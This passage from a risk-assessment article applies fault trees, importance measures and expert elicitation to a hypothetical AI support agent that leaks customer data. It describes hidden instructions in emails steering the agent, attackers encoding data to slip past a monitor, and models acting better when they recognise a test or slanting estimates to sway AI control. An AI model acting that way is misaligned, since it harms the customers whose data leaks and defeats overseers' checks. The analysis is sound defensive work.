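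The same thing would happen with the support agent. If the company bought a perfect monitor, the FV of the configuration fault would rise from 0.33 to 1, because skipped checks would be the only way left for data to get out. Yet eliminating the fault would lower the probability of a leak by 0.0044, barely more than the 0.0043 before the purchase. Someone comparing the two FVs might think the configuration had become more dangerous.

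This is a good reason to report the absolute reduction, Q − Q₀, alongside FV, and to recalculate the scores after every change. FV can still be used to rank events at a single point in time, because dividing every event's absolute reduction by the same Q cannot change their order.

### Three versions of Fussell-Vesely

A more serious problem is that analysts use the name Fussell-Vesely for three different calculations. The values given so far come from the risk-reduction version, which removes the event and recalculates the tree. *Development of Importance Measures Reflecting the Risk Triplet* (2025), a paper on reactor risk that reviews the traditional measures, defines FV this way.

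Rausand instead defines FV as the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event has occurred, given that the top event has occurred. Hidden instructions appear in the cut sets I-M-R and I-C. The exact probability that at least one of these cut sets occurs is 0.3 × 0.0298 = 0.0089, which is 68 percent of Q.

The remaining version estimates the same thing more simply, by applying the rare-event approximation to both the event's cut sets and the total. For hidden instructions, this gives (0.006 + 0.003) / 0.015 = 0.60.

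| Basic event | Risk reduction | Adding cut sets | Exact probability of cut sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| R | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| I | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| E | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The three versions produce three different orders. The risk-reduction version ranks the monitor and the reviewer first, followed by hidden instructions, the configuration fault and the agent's own error. The version that adds cut sets swaps the last two. The exact version also swaps them, and it ranks hidden instructions narrowly above the monitor and the reviewer.

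The gap between 0.68 and 0.55 comes entirely from years in which a hidden instruction and an error both occur. Blocking the hidden instruction would not prevent a release then, because the agent's own error would still cause an attempt. The exact cut-set version counts these years towards both causes, while the risk-reduction version counts them towards neither. They contribute 0.06 × 0.0298 = 0.0018 to the top event's probability, or 14 percent of it.

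In the weekly tree, two causes almost never occur together. Hidden instructions score 0.61 or 0.62 in every version, the agent's own error scores 0.38 or 0.39, and all three versions give the same ranking. The versions agree only when the events are rare, or at least rarely occur together.

Reactor analysts can often ignore the problem for this reason. The parts in Laitonen and Niemelä's water line have failure probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, and NRC staff reviewing a method for classifying pipes refer to rupture frequencies as low as 1 in 100 million a year. Estimates for AI systems are often 0.1 or higher, as they are here, and with probabilities that large, the choice of version can change which failure ranks first.

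Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, recommend the risk-reduction version, which they call fractional contribution and other sources call criticality importance. All three work for RiskSpectrum, which makes risk analysis software, and they argue partly that this version works with modern exact algorithms. Their main argument, which holds for any software, is that a cut-set score by definition includes cases in which the top event would have happened anyway, so more precise arithmetic cannot remove them.

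The exact cut-set version may still be useful to someone investigating an incident. If a serious release has occurred and the company knows nothing else about it, there is a 68 percent chance that a hidden instruction was among the causes. Someone deciding what to buy needs to know how much risk a purchase would remove, so from here on FV means the risk-reduction version.

### Scores for groups of failures

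A single purchase can affect several basic events. For example, a new underlying model might follow fewer hidden instructions and also make fewer errors of its own. The company would like to work out the value of that change from the scores of the individual events.

In *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) point out that the importance of a group of components has no simple relationship to the importance of each component. They also note that the measures usually don't account for uncertainty in the probabilities, so the rankings may not be robust.

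The support agent shows how irregular the relationship is:

| Group | FV of each event | FV of the group | RAW of each event | RAW of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and reviewer (M, R) | 0.66 and 0.66 | 0.66 | 7.0 and 3.7 | 33.6 |
| Both causes of an attempt (I, E) | 0.55 and 0.32 | 1.00 | 2.3 and 2.3 | 2.3 |

Making both the monitor and the reviewer perfect would reduce the chance of a release no more than making one of them perfect. But if both failed completely, a release would become 33.6 times as likely, the same increase that a permanent configuration fault would cause. This increase can't be seen from either check's RAW alone, which matters if one cause could disable both.

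Vesely replied to the 1998 paper with three pages of "supplemental viewpoints" in the same journal. According to Borgonovo, one of his points was that a component's RAW describes an existing condition, such as a pump being out of service, so a rigorous calculation has to adjust the rest of the model to that condition. If the company knew that the support agent's monitor had broken down, it would probably suspend exports or ask the reviewer to take more care. The RAW of 7.0 leaves out any such reaction, so it describes a monitor that has failed without anyone noticing.

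Cheok, Parry and Sherry's *Response to 'Supplemental viewpoints on the use of importance measures'* (1998) closed the exchange in a single page. According to Laitonen and Niemelä, the discussion in the three pieces held that FV and RAW have no direct functional relation. The two Finnish authors derive one:

RAW = 1 + FV × (1/p − 1)

For the configuration fault, this gives 1 + 0.329 × 99 = 33.6. The claim from 1998 is right in the sense that FV alone does not determine RAW, because RAW also depends on the event's probability. The monitor and the reviewer, for example, have the same FV but different RAWs. Given both FV and the probability, however, RAW adds no information. An analyst who presents FV and RAW as two independent reasons for calling an event important is partly counting the same evidence twice.

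Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, proposed the differential importance measure to deal with changes that affect several events. Its scores add up, so the DIM of a group is the sum of the DIMs of its members, and all the events together score 1. The analyst first has to decide what kind of small change to assume:

| Basic event | DIM, equal changes | DIM, proportional changes |
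|---|---|---|
| C | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| M | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| R | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| I | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.13 |

In the first column, every probability changes by the same amount, and the events rank in the same order as under Birnbaum importance. In the second, every probability changes by the same percentage, and the order matches FV. Borgonovo shows that both matches always hold for models of this kind. Anyone who ranks by Birnbaum importance is therefore assuming that a change of 0.01 is equally plausible for every event. An increase of that size would double the probability of the configuration fault but raise that of hidden instructions by only about 3 percent. Percentage changes seem more realistic for safeguards, since a filter typically stops some fraction of the attempts that reach it.

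The DIM is reliable only for small changes. If the monitor and the reviewer each missed 10 percent fewer attempts, the risk would fall by 12.6 percent, close to the sum of their separate effects, which are 6.6 percent each. If both became perfect, adding the separate effects would give a reduction of 133 percent, but the actual reduction would be 66 percent. For large improvements, the company has to recalculate the tree with all the changes in place.

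### Cut-offs in nuclear regulation

Nuclear plants use these scores to decide how strictly to treat thousands of pieces of equipment. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) allows them to base the requirements for each item on its safety significance. *Development of Importance Measures Reflecting the Risk Triplet* describes FV and RAW as the screening tools in this process, used to identify candidates for the safety-significant group. An item's group affects its inspection, maintenance and quality assurance.

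Screening requires cut-offs. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the NRC's independent advisers to its chairman, gives an example. In some applications, an item counts as highly significant if any of these conditions holds:

- FV is above 0.005 and RAW is above 2
- FV is above 0.1
- RAW is above 100

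These cut-offs would be useless for the support agent, because all five basic events have an FV above 0.3 and would count as highly significant. The cut-offs suit models with a great many events that each contribute a tiny share. The RAW conditions would also work badly for AI systems because of the 1/p limit. An event with a probability of 0.5 or more can never have a RAW above 2, and only an event with a probability below 0.01 can have one above 100.

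The committee called the choice of measure "somewhat arbitrary" and listed three limits. The first is that analysts usually score items one at a time, while a decision may affect a whole group of items, which may be significant even if each item looks insignificant. If the analyst split hidden instructions into 200 equally likely kinds, rather than the three considered earlier, each would have an FV of 0.003 and a RAW of 2.3. None would count as highly significant under the cut-offs above, although together they would still account for 55 percent of the risk.

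Second, the scores depend heavily on the scope and quality of the model. The committee gave fires, human performance, and operation at low power or during shutdown as examples of gaps that distort the scores. Leaving out the configuration fault would distort the support agent's scores in the same way. Even a large model may cover only part of a plant. At the February 2000 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, before the letter, the committee's vice chairman, George Apostolakis, said that the South Texas plant had classified some 23,000 to 24,000 items. He said the general perception was that perhaps 100 of them were in the plant's risk model. A panel of operators and engineers judged the rest by asking questions such as whether a failure could start an accident.

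The third limit is that the cut-offs vary between applications. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization* cites a scheme with an FV cut-off of 0.01, twice the committee's example. Some plants also give more weight to RAW than to FV, and the committee wrote that nobody knew how these choices related to the actual risk of core damage. Laitonen and Niemelä show that, with fixed cut-offs, improving one component can change another's risk group. In their water line, making the second pump ten times more reliable cuts the system's failure probability to a quarter of its original value. With cut-offs of 0.1 for FV and 1,000 for RAW, the same improvement moves the unchanged valve next to that pump straight from the low-risk group to the high-risk group.

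Plant engineers at the meeting also had reservations. Tom Hook, who managed nuclear safety oversight at the San Onofre plant in California, accepted FV and RAW for screening, but only alongside a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes the inputs and recalculates the model. He said the measures alone could not establish whether an item's significance was high or low.

Some plants avoided importance measures altogether. The committee's letter describes an alternative, Top Event Prevention Analysis, which identifies success paths, the combinations of things that have to go right. The support agent's tree has three minimal ways to rule out a release. The company could prevent both causes of an attempt, or combine a sound configuration with either a perfect monitor or a perfect reviewer. No single repair is enough, and neither check can be relied on without a sound configuration, a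 dependence that a list of FVs does not show.

The committee preferred to calculate how each option would change the risk of an accident, and to use importance measures where that calculation is too difficult. For the equipment under discussion, nobody had quantified how stricter or looser requirements would affect the failure rates. A company whose fault tree has only five basic events can often do the calculation directly. For example, if a filter would block half of the hidden instructions, the analyst can replace 0.3 with 0.15 and find that the probability of a serious release falls from 0.0131 to 0.0095.

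## Obtaining probabilities from experts and tests

In the support agent's tree, the monitor misses one attempt in ten. A real company would have to get that number from evidence, mainly expert judgement and tests. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. The structure is needed because people misread questions, influence each other and are often too sure of their answers.

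### Asking about the monitor

Experts will interpret the question "How often does the monitor miss an attempt?" in different ways. One may estimate misses per month and another misses per attempt. They may also disagree about whether ten small exports count as one attempt. A better question would be: "Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 releases, each with the records of at least 1,000 customers. How many will the monitor approve, in its current version and with its current settings?"

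The analyst's question also has to specify the mix of causes behind the attempts, because otherwise each expert will assume a different one. In the tree, hidden instructions cause about 60 percent of attempts and the agent's own errors cause about 40 percent. Attackers may disguise the data, so suppose the monitor misses 14 percent of attacks but only 4 percent of errors. The average is still 10 percent, but the probability of pathway I-M-R rises from 0.006 to 0.0084, and that of E-M-R falls from 0.004 to 0.0016.

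*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how easily eliciting probabilities from experts goes wrong. The researchers asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help, given the hardest hacking exercise the model could solve. The experts wanted to know how well the target was defended, how long the group had, and whether the model could solve the exercise once or consistently. Seven people answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

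The analyst should ask for a range as well as a best estimate. A common format has three quantiles. The expert names a value that the true rate has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a value that it has a 95 percent chance of falling below. The experts first answer alone, then share their reasons, then answer again. With an invented panel of five, the result might be:

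| Expert | First median | Reason given | Second estimate (5%, median, 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | The monitor did well in the supplier's demonstration | 0.03, 0.08, 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | A similar filter at another company missed about this many | 0.04, 0.10, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.002 | Counted misses as a share of all exports | 0.02, 0.06, 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.40 | Attackers can encode the data so that it looks harmless | 0.07, 0.18, 0.45 |
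| 5 | 0.08 | No direct evidence, but typical of such tools | 0.03, 0.08, 0.20 |

Expert 3 had misread the question and corrected their answer. Expert 4 lowered their estimate after hearing about the other filter. The remaining experts either raised their estimates after hearing about encoded data or left them unchanged.

The analyst still has to combine the five estimates into one. The average of the second medians is 0.10. The analyst can get a range by averaging the probabilities that the experts give to each possible value. For the monitor, this gives a range of about 0.03 to 0.29 and a median of 0.09, if each expert's uncertainty is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). Averaging the experts' lower and upper limits instead gives a narrower range, 0.04 to 0.25. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) calls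 averaging the limits "a very common and rather severe mistake". If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, it gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider wrong.

Either method supports the 0.1 in the tree, but the two can give very different results. In one of the studies that Cooke and colleagues review, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from pooling the distributions first.

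### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Several established protocols organise these steps, and they differ mainly in how much the experts talk and whether they have to agree:

| Protocol | How experts exchange views | How the final estimate arises |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | In writing, through anonymous summaries over several rounds | Experts revise until their estimates converge |
| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | In a meeting with a facilitator, after private first estimates | The group agrees on one distribution that an impartial observer might accept |
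| IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) | In a discussion between two private estimates | The analyst averages the second estimates |
| Cooke's classical model | Optional | The analyst weights experts by their answers to questions with known answers |

Anonymity in Delphi makes it harder for a senior person to dominate, but the method is slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) estimates that a three-round study takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, took several hundred experts and several years. A company with one AI support agent will not run a study that large. The malware workshop, which used IDEA, took two hours, with 15 minutes for each of its five exercises, and paid each participant $200.

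Its raw data also show how estimates changed when the experts discussed them in two separate groups. For the fourth exercise, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, Group A's first estimates were 40, 55 and 60 percent, and Group B's were 32 and 35 percent. After the discussion, Group A's estimates were 55, 60 and 60 percent, and Group B's were both 33 percent. The estimates within each group had moved closer together, but the gap between the group averages had grown from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A had concluded that a model able to solve such hard problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that real malware development was too messy for the exercises to reveal much. A company that had convened only one of these groups would have seen close agreement and might have mistaken it for accuracy. For that reason, IDEA, which collects separate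 second estimates, seems a better choice than a protocol that aims for consensus, and two small panels are more informative than one large one.

### Scoring the experts

Analysts can judge which expert to trust from the experts' track records, but not from how much they agree. In the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions, which come from their own field and have answers the analyst knows or will soon know. A company could base calibration questions on its old test results, for example by asking how many of 500 planted exports the previous version of the monitor had approved.

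Each expert gives the same three quantiles for every question. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5 percent of the true values below the lowest quantile, 45 percent in each of the two middle intervals and 5 percent above the highest. If pᵢ are these expected shares and sᵢ are the observed shares over N questions, the mismatch is:

I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

For a well-calibrated expert, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one. Cooke calls it statistical accuracy. Two invented experts who answered ten questions show how it behaves:

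| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to median | Median to 95% | Above 95% quantile | 2N × I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Cautious expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Confident expert | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10.6 | 0.014 |

Half of the true values fell outside the confident expert's ranges, when only a tenth should have.

Calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a background distribution, normally a flat one that spans all the experts' answers. The formula is Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the background that falls in each interval. If the background for a miss rate runs from 0 to 0.5, an expert with quantiles of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30 scores 0.43, and one with 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 scores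 1.98.

Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores. If those ranges were typical of the cautious and the confident expert, their products would be 0.35 and 0.028, so the cautious expert would get 93 percent of the total weight. Calibration determines the result because it varies by factors of thousands, while information usually varies much less. In the usual version of the model, the analyst also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, which is chosen to give the pooled distribution the best score.

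Most experts do badly on this test. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies from after 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05, low enough to reject the hypothesis that they were well calibrated. A low score can result from estimates that are consistently too high or too low, or from ranges that are too narrow. Analysts had selected these specialists for professional studies, so a company should not expect better from its own engineers.

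### Do the weights help?

If experts differ this much, weighting them by performance should give better results than weighting them equally. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that it did in 32 of 33 studies, but this was an easy test because analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to evaluate them.

Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Weighting performed better than equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could have been chance. Using the same approach, Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but later found no significant difference across 40.

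Cooke replied that testing by removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose a coin has landed heads and tails equally often, and one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 while another gives it 0.2. Both deserve the same weight, so the pooled probability is 0.5. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, which lowers the pooled probability of tails to 0.32 when the pool is tested on that tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the test is unfair and doesn't establish that weighting works.

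Colson and Cooke therefore calculated the weights from 80 percent of the questions and tested them on the other 20 percent, for every possible split. Weighting did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, and Cooke and colleagues later updated the count to 42 of 49. Either result would be very unlikely by chance. The advantage comes from narrower ranges, which made the weighted pools considerably more informative on the held-out questions. Their average calibration score on those questions was worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.

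The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 splits of the questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which questions the analyst held out.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) examines this problem in simulations. With eight experts and 20 calibration questions, the usual cut-off gave almost all the weight to one or two experts and did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. Weights without a cut-off had prediction scores 13 to 19 percent better than equal weights.

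There is stronger evidence that the differences between experts are real. Cooke and colleagues randomly redistributed each panel's answers among its members, creating 1,000 scrambled panels per study. If the differences were due to luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded those of 95 percent of the scrambled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Nane and Cooke (2024) analysed 6,761 forecasts in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* and found that the choice of question matters even more than the choice of expert. An expert's score on easy questions may therefore be a poor guide to performance on hard ones.

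Cooke wrote or co-wrote most of this favourable evidence, and other ways of pooling also do well. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tests a Bayesian method on 45 older studies and finds that it beats both equal weights and Cooke's weights more often than not, with a smaller lead over Cooke's. For the support agent, a reasonable compromise would be to ask the experts roughly ten calibration questions, weight them without a cut-off and check whether using equal weights changes the answer much.

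### Expert estimates about AI

Nobody can yet score the malware estimates in this way, because the true success rates are unknown. But Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the two groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, so at least one group must have been wrong by 8.3 points or more on average. Professional forecasters might do better than specialists, but Jackson and colleagues regard it as an open question whether forecasters can estimate how much a model's abilities help with one step of a cyberattack.

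The workshop was a pilot for a larger project by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Its aim is to convert benchmark scores, which developers already publish, into the probabilities that a risk model needs. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the procedure:

1. Rank the tasks in a benchmark by difficulty and select about five that cover the range.
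2. For each task, ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times out of ten, and to estimate the probability of a given step in the scenario.
3. Ask for a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the limits.
4. Hold a discussion, collect second estimates and interpolate between the five tasks.

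Researchers can then convert a new model's benchmark score into a probability without convening another panel of experts. In the pilot, the experts started from a 25 percent chance that the criminals would succeed without a language model. They raised it to between 30 and 35 percent for the models of early 2025 and to 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

The support agent's company could do something similar by asking what share of real attempts the monitor would miss if a given disguise were the hardest one it could detect. The weak point is the inference from the test to real use, which is what divided Groups A and B. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The inference is larger when no suitable benchmark exists. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI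 Misuse* (2025), which applies the procedure to nine attack scenarios, found no good benchmark for deceiving people, so it used tests of hacking skill instead.

The procedure also takes each expert up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. To check the starting values, the SaferAI team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one reviewer in a field with fairly good data.

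### Language models as simulated experts

Because experts are scarce, researchers have tried using language models instead. Lorenz and Fritz ran Delphi panels in which one model played five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. To test accuracy, they hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points across three benchmarks. Predicting the average of the other agents' success rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

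On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's panel of simulated experts differed from the human experts in Group A by 5 points on average, much less than the two human groups differed from each other. Being close to Group A is not evidence that the panel was accurate, because Group B may have been right instead.

These results support using models for a first draft, but there are three reasons not to rely on them for the monitor's miss rate. First, the accuracy test was favourable because the panel could see how similar agents had done, and a company with a new monitor has no such information. Second, the panel's ranges were too narrow, containing the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Third, the five simulated experts' opinions are not independent. When the same model played different characters, their estimates differed by 2.4 points in the first round and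 only 0.5 after the discussion, while estimates from different models playing the same character still differed by 4.4 points. A panel should therefore combine several models, and the analyst should look at the spread in the first round, before the estimates converge.

Simulated experts can misread questions too. In one task, the briefing gave a 30 percent chance that a victim pays a ransom and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from the result, although the question was about the amount paid when a victim does pay. The mistake showed in their written reasons, and a new run with a clearer question fixed it, whereas a human panel would have had to be reconvened.

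Jackson and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the tool belongs to the same class of systems as the system it assesses. If the company's monitor and its simulated expert are built on related models, the expert may never consider a disguise that fools the monitor. The estimate would then be too low where the monitor is weakest. A more capable model might also slant its answers if it recognised that they would influence how people control AI systems. The objection doesn't rule out simulated experts, but they should be tested on calibration questions with known answers, as human experts are, and people should review estimates about failures the models may share.

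### What the company can measure

The company can measure the probabilities for much of the tree directly. For example, it can plant cases (fake attempts with fake customer records) and count how many the monitor approves. If the monitor approved 30 of 300, the miss rate would be 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 14 percent. That is far narrower than the hypothetical panel's range of 3 to 29 percent.

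If the monitor caught all 300, the company should not enter a miss rate of zero, because that would delete two pathways from the tree. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials with no misses, the upper bound is about 1 percent.

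The upper bound is valid only if the 300 cases are independent. If they were variations on ten templates, and the monitor treated all variations of a template alike, the company would in effect have run ten trials, and the upper bound would be 26 percent.

The other basic events allow similar measurements, though each leaves something to judgement:

| Basic event | What the company can count | What remains to be judged |
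|---|---|---|
| M: monitor misses the attempt | Planted attempts that the monitor approves | Whether real attempts are harder to detect |
| R: reviewer misses the attempt | Planted exports, mixed into the normal queue, that the reviewer approves | Whether the reviewer does worse on attempts that got past the monitor |
| C: configuration fault | Spot checks that find exports skipping the checks | How long faults last, and faults the spot check can't detect |
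| I: hidden instruction | Planted instructions that the agent follows | How many real ones arrive, and how good they are |
| E: agent's own error | Errors in logged or repeated tasks | Errors too rare to have appeared yet |

The rarer the event, the more trials this takes. Suppose that 200 emails with hidden instructions arrive in a year. The yearly chance of an attempt is 0.3 if the agent follows about one in 560 of them. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher, testers would need about 1,700 trials without a failure, which is feasible with automated tests but hardly with a human reviewer. A daily spot check of the configuration gives 365 results a year, but if the settings change only once a month, there are closer to 12 independent trials, and a year without a failure would leave an upper bound of 22 percent. Much of the evidence for a value as low as 0.01 will therefore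 have to come from experts.

### Replaying an incident

A single incident shows that a failure is possible but provides little information about its rate. Replaying the incident can help estimate that rate. Suppose that a hidden instruction once led the support agent to attempt a release. The company could recreate the situation with the same email and fake customer records, run the agent 200 times and count the attempts. If the agent attempted a release in 30 of those runs (again an invented number), the rate would be 15 percent.

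The result is a conditional rate, the chance of an attempt given that email. The company would still have to combine it with how often such emails arrive, which replays can't measure. Testers can also change one condition at a time and run the agent again, for example after adding a warning about hidden instructions to its settings. If the rate stayed at 15 percent, the company should not count the warning as a safeguard.

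Comparing two versions of the underlying model by replay is harder because a model may recognise that it is being tested, a concern that Jackson and colleagues report among experts. If a newer version attempted fewer releases but also remarked more often that it seemed to be in a test, an evaluator couldn't tell from the rates alone how much of the improvement was real and how much came from the model behaving better under observation.

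### From test rates to real use

Models that recognise tests are only one reason a measured rate may not hold in use. Jackson and colleagues point out that developers design most evaluations to be repeatable and comparable under controlled conditions, while a risk model needs rates for messy settings with opponents who adapt. Human reviewers may also pay more attention than usual when they know the queue contains planted cases. A result applies only to the version tested, so an update to the monitor or the agent calls for new trials.

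The mix of test cases can matter as much as any of these factors. Suppose the monitor misses 2 percent of plain attempts and 30 percent of encoded ones. If four-fifths of the planted cases are plain, the test will show a miss rate of 7.6 percent. If four-fifths of real attempts are encoded, the miss rate in use will be 24.4 percent, more than three times as high, even though the test measured the rate for each type correctly.

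The company can deal with this by reporting the two rates separately and asking the experts only what share of real attempts will be encoded. That question still requires judgement, but it is narrower than asking how often the monitor will fail, and the company can revise the answer when it sees its first real attacks.

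## Safeguards that fail together and attackers who adapt

In the support agent's tree, the chance that the monitor and the reviewer both miss an attempt is 0.02, which assumes their misses are independent. But the monitor blocks the attempts it catches, so the reviewer sees only the ones the monitor missed. If the two checks tend to miss the same attempts, the reviewer will miss more than 20 percent of the attempts that reach review.

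The chance of an attack is also fixed in the tree, although attackers may change their plans when the company changes its defences.

### Why two checks miss the same attempts

In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail from one shared cause. If the reviewer relies on summaries from a language model, and the monitor runs on the same base model, one blind spot can affect both. Even two different models may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. The monitor and the reviewer may also read the same log. If a software fault leaves the recipient's address out of that log, neither can notice that the address is wrong.

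Even checks with nothing in common can miss the same attempts, because some attempts are harder to recognise than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a quarter of 1,000 attempts are hard, and that the reviewer sees all 1,000:

| Attempts | Monitor misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 easy | 15 (2%) | 60 (8%) | 1 |
| 250 hard | 85 (34%) | 140 (56%) | 48 |
| 1,000 in all | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) | 49 |

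Within each row, the two checks miss attempts independently. But most of the attempts the monitor misses are hard, so the reviewer misses about 49 of those 100 instead of 20. Keeping the reviewer entirely separate from the monitor would not change this.

### The beta factor and the conditional probability

The simplest model of common-cause failure, which the international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests, adds one number to the calculation. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failure probability that comes from causes that disable all its copies at once. For two identical components that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately:

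βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the shared cause, and the second is the coincidence of two separate failures.

A small β matters a great deal when the components are reliable. Two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 starts would both fail once in a million starts if they were independent, but 11 times in a million if β were 1 percent. For two monitors that each miss one attempt in ten, the same β would raise the chance that both miss an attempt only from 0.0100 to 0.0108. Safeguards this weak often fail together by coincidence, so only a large β would change the result much.

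Nuclear analysts can estimate the overlap from failure records, but AI deployments have no comparable records. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe a related model based on the share of failure events that disabled more than one component. For one type of pump failure, that share is about 1 percent overall and 3.5 percent when the cause is environmental, such as debris or heat. The estimates are becoming harder to update because recorded common-cause events at American plants fell from about 33 a year around 2000 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

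The beta factor also fits the support agent poorly, because a monitor and a human reviewer are not copies of one component and have different miss rates. The analyst can instead ask the experts for the conditional probability directly: "Of 100 attempts that the monitor has approved, how many would the reviewer also approve?" If the answer is 50, the calculation becomes:

- Both checks miss: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05
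- Checks fail: 0.05 + 0.01 − (0.05 × 0.01) = 0.0595
- Top event: 0.44 × 0.0595 = 0.026

A serious release would then occur about once in 38 years, twice the rate calculated from the original tree. The reviewer's overall miss rate can still be 20 percent if they would miss only about 17 percent of the attempts that the monitor catches, for which a second check is of no use.

Jackson and colleagues note that simpler risk models often treat their variables as independent. At least one published fault tree for AI does this. Bayesian networks, diagrams of how each probability depends on others, can represent the dependence, but experts find their inputs hard to estimate. With two checks, the analyst needs only one conditional probability, the chance that the second check misses an attempt the first has missed. A third check would require another, the chance that it misses an attempt both of the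 others have missed.

### How the overlap changes the ranking

The analyst can also add the shared cause to the tree as a basic event. A cause that defeats both checks in 4 percent of attempts would give the same top-event probability, if the monitor and the reviewer independently missed 6 and 17 percent of the remaining attempts. The FV scores depend on which version the analyst draws:

| Basic event | Independent checks | Reviewer misses half of what the monitor misses | Same overlap, shown as a separate event |
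|---|---|---|---|
| M: monitor misses the attempt | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| R: reviewer misses the attempt | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| I: hidden instruction | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| E: agent's own error | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| C: configuration fault | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Shared cause | – | – | 0.66 |

Repairing the configuration fault would still lower the chance of a release by about 0.004, but the total risk has grown, so the fault falls clearly to last place. The scores for the two causes of an attempt stay the same because preventing an attempt helps equally however the checks fail.

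The last two columns describe the same danger but support different spending decisions. A monitor that never missed anything would remove 83 percent of the risk. An upgrade that fixed only the monitor's own weaknesses, and left the shared one in place, would remove at most 17 percent. If the company can repair the shared cause, such as an incomplete log, that repair should come first. If the overlap arises because some attempts are hard to recognise, there may be no single repair, and showing the overlap as a separate event would misleadingly suggest one.

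### Adding a second monitor

Suppose the company is considering a second monitor that also misses 10 percent of attempts. The company would block an export if either monitor flagged it. To isolate the effect, also suppose the reviewer's misses are independent, as in the original tree.

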